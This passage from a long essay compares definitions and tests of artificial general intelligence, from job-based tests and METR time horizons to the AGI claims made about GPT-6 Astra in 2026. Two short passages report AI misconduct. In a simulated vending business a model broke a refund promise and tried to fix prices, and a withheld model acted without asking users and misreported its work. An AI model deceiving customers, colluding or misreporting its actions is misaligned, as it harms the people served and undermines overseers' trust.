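| Nilsson, 2005 | Listed jobs | Acceptable | Not part of the score | Included |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not specified | Not excluded |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016–2023 | Every task, or every occupation | Better than human workers | Lower than for human workers | Included |
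| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical tasks in non-physical occupations | Better than nine professionals in ten | At most five times that of human labour | Excluded |

A housekeeping cleaner's work counts in Nilsson's test but not in the 2026 panel's definition. The likely reason is that language models learned to write contracts and computer programs before any robot could clean an unfamiliar house. A forecast about office work is also useful to employers even if robots take much longer. But it is misleading to compare the panel's forecast of 2050 with Grace and colleagues' forecast of 2047 as though both were about the same machine.

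### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much work AI can do on its own comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

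The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

The horizon falls sharply if the model has to be more reliable. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending the same curve gives about seven minutes at 90 per cent. An employer who can easily check the result and run the model again may accept 50 per cent, but even 90 per cent is far too low for a payroll or a prescription.

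Reliability has been improving too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median forecast among the panel's experts for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

These results don't show that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours, because METR's tasks come with instructions and a clear end, and most have answers that a computer can check. Employees spend part of the day on less defined work, such as finding out what a customer wants or remembering why a colleague made an unusual choice last year.

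### Two benchmarks with opposite results

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers more kinds of work. According to *When will AI take my job?*, experts from 44 professions in nine large sectors of the American economy contributed 1,320 tasks from their own work, along with their own solutions. OpenAI chose professions in which most tasks are not manual. Other experts then compared the human and machine solutions without knowing which was which. At the launch in September 2025, they judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the human's or better in 47.6 per cent of tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

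The Remote Labor Index, released a month after GDPval, gave a very different impression. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from projects on freelance platforms, including work in architecture, game development and video production. According to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*, the projects had taken people more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, or about $23 an hour. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of them to an acceptable standard. The Washington Post (2026) lists making 3D product animations, transcribing music and formatting research papers among the tasks, and quotes one of the researchers as saying that models were not close to automating real jobs.

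That verdict applies to the agents of October 2025, whose time horizons were only a few hours. GDPval tested models of nearly the same age, but its tasks typically take an expert about a day and come with the necessary documents. A freelance project often takes much longer, and the client wants a finished product, such as a video or a playable game, which one bad file can spoil. So a model can write a better report than an accountant and still fail to deliver what a client ordered.

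*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how well AI models perform tasks from O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations. GPT-5 turned each suitable task into six realistic examples that required only text, and people with experience of the job judged the models' answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the chance of an answer reaching a "superior" standard never exceeded 50 per cent for tasks of any length.

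The models did worse on legal and IT work than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance workers. Those tasks, such as writing a roofing estimate, are only part of the job, so the result does not mean that construction is easier to automate.

### Giving an AI a business

Running a business combines many tasks, and the result can be measured in money. Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "new Turing test" in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would need to find a product that people want, have it designed, negotiate with a manufacturer and sell it. He conceded that machines could not yet do this, and thought that people should discuss the dangers, and probably pause, before anyone released such a system.

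The published experiments have been more modest. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and finished with less money than it started with. Newer models with better tools later ran the shop mostly at a profit.

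In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent a shop in San Francisco, with a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. The agent advertised for staff, interviewed people and hired them, so it got people to do physical work for it in the way Bostrom had expected. The shop lost money, but so do many new shops run by people, and there was no comparison shop, so the loss is weak evidence about whether the agent was worse than an ordinary shopkeeper. The hiring is clearer evidence of what the agent could do, since it required no deception, only a budget and a legal owner.

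Agents have done much better in simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a bigger multiple than Suleyman asked for. It was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and because the score was in dollars, misconduct could raise it unless somebody caught it. The model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and when it had competitors it tried to fix prices with them.

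A machine could also miss Suleyman's target and still be as capable as most people, since hardly any competent shopkeeper could multiply their money by ten in a few months. If it met the target only once, it might have been lucky.

### Do wages and profits measure ability?

What people will pay for depends on markets and laws as well as on skill. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* points out that people could keep their livelihoods even if a machine could do their jobs from start to finish, because customers prefer a human or the law protects the job. For example, the law may bar a hospital from letting a machine sign prescriptions, however good the machine's diagnoses are. Conversely, a very limited program can take over a job if customers put up with worse service.

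Automation also changes the value of work. If software translates a contract for a few cents, translating contracts is no longer worth much. A machine could therefore fall short of the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" because the work it automated had lost its value.

Nilsson answered much of this by proposing to test whether people can automate a job, not whether anyone has. He expected many jobs of his time to disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. Grace and colleagues likewise told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to leave out anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The 2026 panel compares machines with how well people did their jobs in 2025, so later changes to those jobs don't alter the standard.

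This reply works, but it makes the definition harder to apply. If adoption doesn't count, employment statistics and company profits can't show whether the definition has been met, so someone has to design a fair test for each job. For some jobs, it is also hard to say what the test should cover once the advantage of being human is excluded. For example, a couple may want a marriage counsellor who has been married.

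The Foresight Institute adds that, under the economic law of comparative advantage, a machine better than people at everything need not take all the work. Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or pack 10 boxes in an hour, and a person can write one report or pack five boxes. In each hour the machine spends packing, it could have written 20 reports, so its owner gains by paying the person to pack. The law does not guarantee that the person can live on the pay, and the argument weakens if machines become so cheap that the owner can buy another.

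### Work outside the tests

O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used GPT-4o to pick out tasks that people can complete on a computer, in occupations that mainly involve computers. The study found that the model had wrongly excluded some occupations, such as nursing. The final list has 10,131 tasks and leaves out 46 per cent of those in O\*NET.

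That is a fair rough estimate of the share of work that time horizons, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cannot measure, since all of them test what a machine can do through a computer. The estimate is slightly too high for the text-only study, which included the paperwork of builders and maintenance workers. The agents that ran shops had people do any physical work.

Stricter rules exclude a far larger share of tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) applied a similar filter for computer work but also dropped tasks that people do no more than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks, or 11 per cent. Many of the dropped tasks are rare rather than physical, so the 89 per cent excluded is not an estimate of manual work.

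Both counts weight every task equally, whether a thousand people do it or three million, so neither measures the share of hours or wages. The robot trials in homes and factories cover a little of the manual work. O\*NET omits unpaid work, including most of the cooking, cleaning and care that people do in their own homes.

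## Definitions by mental ability, and the AGI claims of 2026

The forecasters of 2026 removed physical work from a definition that had once included it, whereas researchers who define AGI by mental ability have mostly left it out from the start. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compared nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles for a better one in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI".

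### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues judged a machine by what it can do, regardless of what goes on inside it, so they set Searle's question aside. Like Nilsson, they also counted what the machine could do if people let it.

They rated systems on two axes. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and performance is how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. A machine's written English, for instance, competes only with that of fluent, literate adults. These were some of their ratings in September 2023:

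| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
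| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks. ChatGPT could write a short essay as well as a competent adult, but it was weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts, so it counted only as an "Emerging AGI".

The word "most" is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues proposed no list of tasks. They also declined to set a pass mark, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Until researchers agree on the tasks, nobody can show that a machine is a Competent AGI, but anyone can argue that it is not one yet by pointing to ordinary mental tasks it fails. Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of the mental abilities that an AGI should match.

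Morris and colleagues pointed out that most earlier definitions did not require physical tasks and that robots lagged behind. They accepted that physical skill makes a machine more general, and that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world. The lag is a poor reason to leave physical tasks out, because omitting whatever machines do badly only makes a definition easier to meet. A better reason, which also counts against Harnad's test, is that paralysis doesn't make a person less intelligent.

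Autonomy has a separate scale, from "tool" through "consultant", "collaborator" and "expert" to "agent". A grammar checker is a tool, because the writer stays in control. A model that summarises documents on request is a consultant, while an agent works without continuous supervision. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose how much autonomy to allow. For example, a learner taking a driving test would have to drive even if the car could drive itself perfectly.

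Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable only at about the Exceptional level. Companies have not waited for that level to release agents such as Dots and Muse, which act through their users' accounts. But OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026. According to a column in Infobae, the model sometimes went ahead with tasks in tests without asking the user, and did not always report properly what it had done. Knowing when to ask a person is one of the mental skills that Morris and colleagues required, along with the ability to learn new tasks.

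Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", because generality comes in degrees. A driverless car does more than a Go program and much less than a chatbot, but the car and the Go program share the narrow column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed six steps, from no task at all to every mental task people can do. They also rated "efficacy", or how far a system can change its surroundings. Higher numbers mean more of each quality:

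| System | What it can affect | Efficacy | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A simulated Go board | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | What people think and decide | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Computers, through commands | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | Streets and traffic | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo's car has the most autonomy and the greatest effect on its surroundings, but it is less general than either language model, so readers cannot infer a machine's power from its generality alone. The scale is still coarse, since it puts ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable Claude on the same step. The next step up requires success in the "majority" of mental domains, a term hardly clearer than "most".

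### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supplied the list of tasks that Morris and colleagues had left for later. They define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which psychologists base most modern intelligence tests. The theory sorts mental abilities into groups according to which test results tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10 per cent:

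| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Pick the nonsense words out of a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
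| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot the flat shape that will not fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
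| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has narrower parts with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, working out what other people know 2, planning 1, and adapting to an unstated rule 1. GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adapting to an unstated rule. People grade by hand with the best tests they can find, so two graders may reach different totals. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 overall, with 10 of those points coming from seeing and hearing and none from storing memories.

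The total depends heavily on the rule for combining the parts. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. If the weakest ability set the score, GPT-5 would get zero. They admit that a system with a score of 90 per cent and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results rather than the total alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify whether a machine may wait for a prompt. If it may, an AGI would never need to start anything on its own.

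Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to test mental ability rather than physical equipment. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the psychologists' list of 16 human abilities on which their test is based. A few of their tasks come close to testing physical skills. In one, the AI must say which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but it doesn't have to move the zip. Another tests control of a mouse pointer, so an AI needs some means of action to get full marks.

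Nobody appears to have published a total for a model newer than GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November 2026. Newer models would probably do better at induction, since they now solve most of Chollet's puzzles. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gave a 50 per cent chance that some model would score at least 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that the team expected memory storage to need a research breakthrough and ordinary engineering to fill the other gaps.

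The team distinguished AGI from the points at which AI becomes dangerous or replaces workers. They defined "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack power grids, and "Self-Sustaining AI", which can gather resources and defend itself, as separate kinds that might arrive before or after AGI. "Replacement AI", which makes human labour obsolete, must also do physical work.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei paid more attention to what the machine would be connected to. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) avoided the term AGI and described a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, as a person working from home can. It can work on its own at tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory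 equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Disconnecting a machine from the network would not lower a perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but the machine would no longer fit Amodei's, which requires access as well as intelligence. This makes Amodei's account a better guide to what such a machine could change. He also expected the outside world to slow the machine down, since even a very clever scientist has to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish.

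By late 2026 models had most of the connections on Amodei's list, and one directed a robot in the HomeBody experiment. In mathematics they had surpassed most prize-winners. They were less dependable on long jobs. METR's longest time horizons were 27 hours, a task length at which a model fails half the time, whereas Amodei had asked for work lasting weeks.

### Does AGI already exist?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, the textbook author, argued in 2023 that it did. Language models could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages, and pick up a new task from a few examples, without separate training for each. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas regards generality and skill as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely hold a conversation. He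 thinks that predicting text forces a model to learn about whatever people write about, so mastering language makes it possible to learn everything else.

Musser notes that people are a doubtful precedent for this, since those who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not separate in a language model. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models were general, but objected that a system that does sums unreliably has not mastered arithmetic, however many other things it can attempt. On their scale, the models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described count as Emerging AGI, so the disagreement is largely about which systems to call AGI.

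In February 2026 a comment in the journal *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim, that AI had reached human-level intelligence. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises their standard as breadth and depth, without requiring perfection or universality. No person can do everything either. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their view that the conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring their own species. Their evidence included AI's success in Turing's game.

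Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered them in the same journal and at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that Chen and colleagues confuse good test results with intelligence, which has to be flexible and reliable in unfamiliar conditions. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

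Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer this as a reason to look beyond behaviour to the process behind it. But confidence on thin evidence is itself behaviour that a test could measure, so the example is better evidence that existing tests are too easy. Reliability remains a fair complaint about newer models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate (a measure of invented answers) of 4.2 per cent on the company's own test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives 51 per cent on a different test, by the firm Artificial Analysis. Both tests showed improvement over the previous model, but a buyer could not tell from either number how often Astra would mislead users in a particular job, such as accounting.

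Other parts of the critics' case are now less convincing. They discounted AI's mathematical results partly because some of the problems it had solved were obscure, but in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. They also accuse others of weakening an original standard of AGI that included autonomous pursuit of goals, but there was hardly a single original standard. Gubrud's definition called for machines usable in industry and war, Goertzel and Wang left the exact definition open, and Legg and Hutter, whom the critics cite, let someone else set the goals.

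A separate objection is that a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from a week at work as a new employee does. Developers work around this by saving notes or by putting months of documents into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions", and say that they are costly and fail on jobs that take days or weeks to learn. Models do differ from people in this way, but how much that matters depends on the job. An employee who consulted perfect notes every morning could manage most office work, but would never develop an intuition for dealing with a difficult client.

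Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. Bach's standard requires a machine to be more efficient than people, so a machine could equal them and still fail it. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

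### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the news conference its president, Greg Brockman, said that if people later asked when AGI was created, the answer would be about this time, and "it might be about this model". He was less guarded in an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Four days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that Huang had already said so in March. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trains its models, so his statements are little evidence of whether AGI has arrived.

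Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI's own figures may explain why. Its charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Astra completed only 41.4 per cent of the tasks in AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a business process from start to finish. Astra did better in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where it completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks.

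Researchers objected on several grounds. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI despite its score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that someone will find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few odd failures would not show much, since clever adults also fail at things children find easy. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

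The AGI Society, which runs the conferences that grew out of Goertzel's workshop, tried to settle the matter with older tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and includes a table comparing Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over the years. The table uses evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. Astra had not taken some of the other tests.

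AGI Society also warns against giving one model credit for another's work. For the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published that month, an internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The distinction matters if AGI has to be a single system, which OpenAI's charter does not require.

### A bet on ten tasks

When Huang announced AGI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied with a test from a bet he had made on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense as a bet only for someone at least 91 per cent sure of winning. The tasks fall into three groups:

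| Ordinary adults | Experts | The most proficient people |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write a short obituary without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written proofs into a form a computer can check |

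A panel of judges will decide the bet at the end of 2027. Developers may adapt a system to each task at a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they may not build ten completely separate systems. Marcus's earlier lists had included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but he and Brundage dropped physical tasks because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

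Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for the video-game task, though those games are simpler than most that people buy. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence for the last task, but a clarification to the bet suggests using 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on every one. Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks. If AI writes neither a book nor a screenplay of the required standard, it will have to succeed at every other task, including the Nobel-calibre discovery.

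Most adults could manage perhaps four of the ten tasks, so they would fail this test of general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but failing would be weak evidence that an AI had not reached the human level.

### Which definitions Astra meets

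Brockman and Huang could have defended their statements under some definitions but not others:

| Definition or test | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | Models of 2023 already did |
| Breadth and depth (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | They accepted models older than Astra |
| Turing's imitation game | Untested | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did well, but with instructions to play a persona |
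| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | Nobody has agreed on the tasks or the pass mark |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | GPT-5 fell far short, and Astra has no published total |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | It fails more than half of the business processes in one test |
| Amodei's powerful AI | No | It cannot reliably do jobs that take weeks |
| Nilsson's employment test | No | More than half of his sample jobs need hands or somebody on the spot |
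| Coffee test | Untested | No robot using Astra has tried the whole protocol |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undecided | The judges have until after 2027 |

The two clear successes come from definitions that require neither a body nor dependable work without supervision. Both clear failures involve long or physical jobs. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore expect the same performance from Astra.

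### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Brockman announced the AGI era, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infobae, the stated reason was that current systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. The order gave officials 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Until then, the new term keeps the old one's definition in federal law, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set.

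A filter that predicts which e-mails are spam fits that description, so it counts as a superintelligence in the federal government's vocabulary. Bostrom reserved the word for a machine that far surpasses people in nearly every field. But the legal definition mentions an effect on the environment and who sets the goals, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. The day after Trump signed the order, Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".
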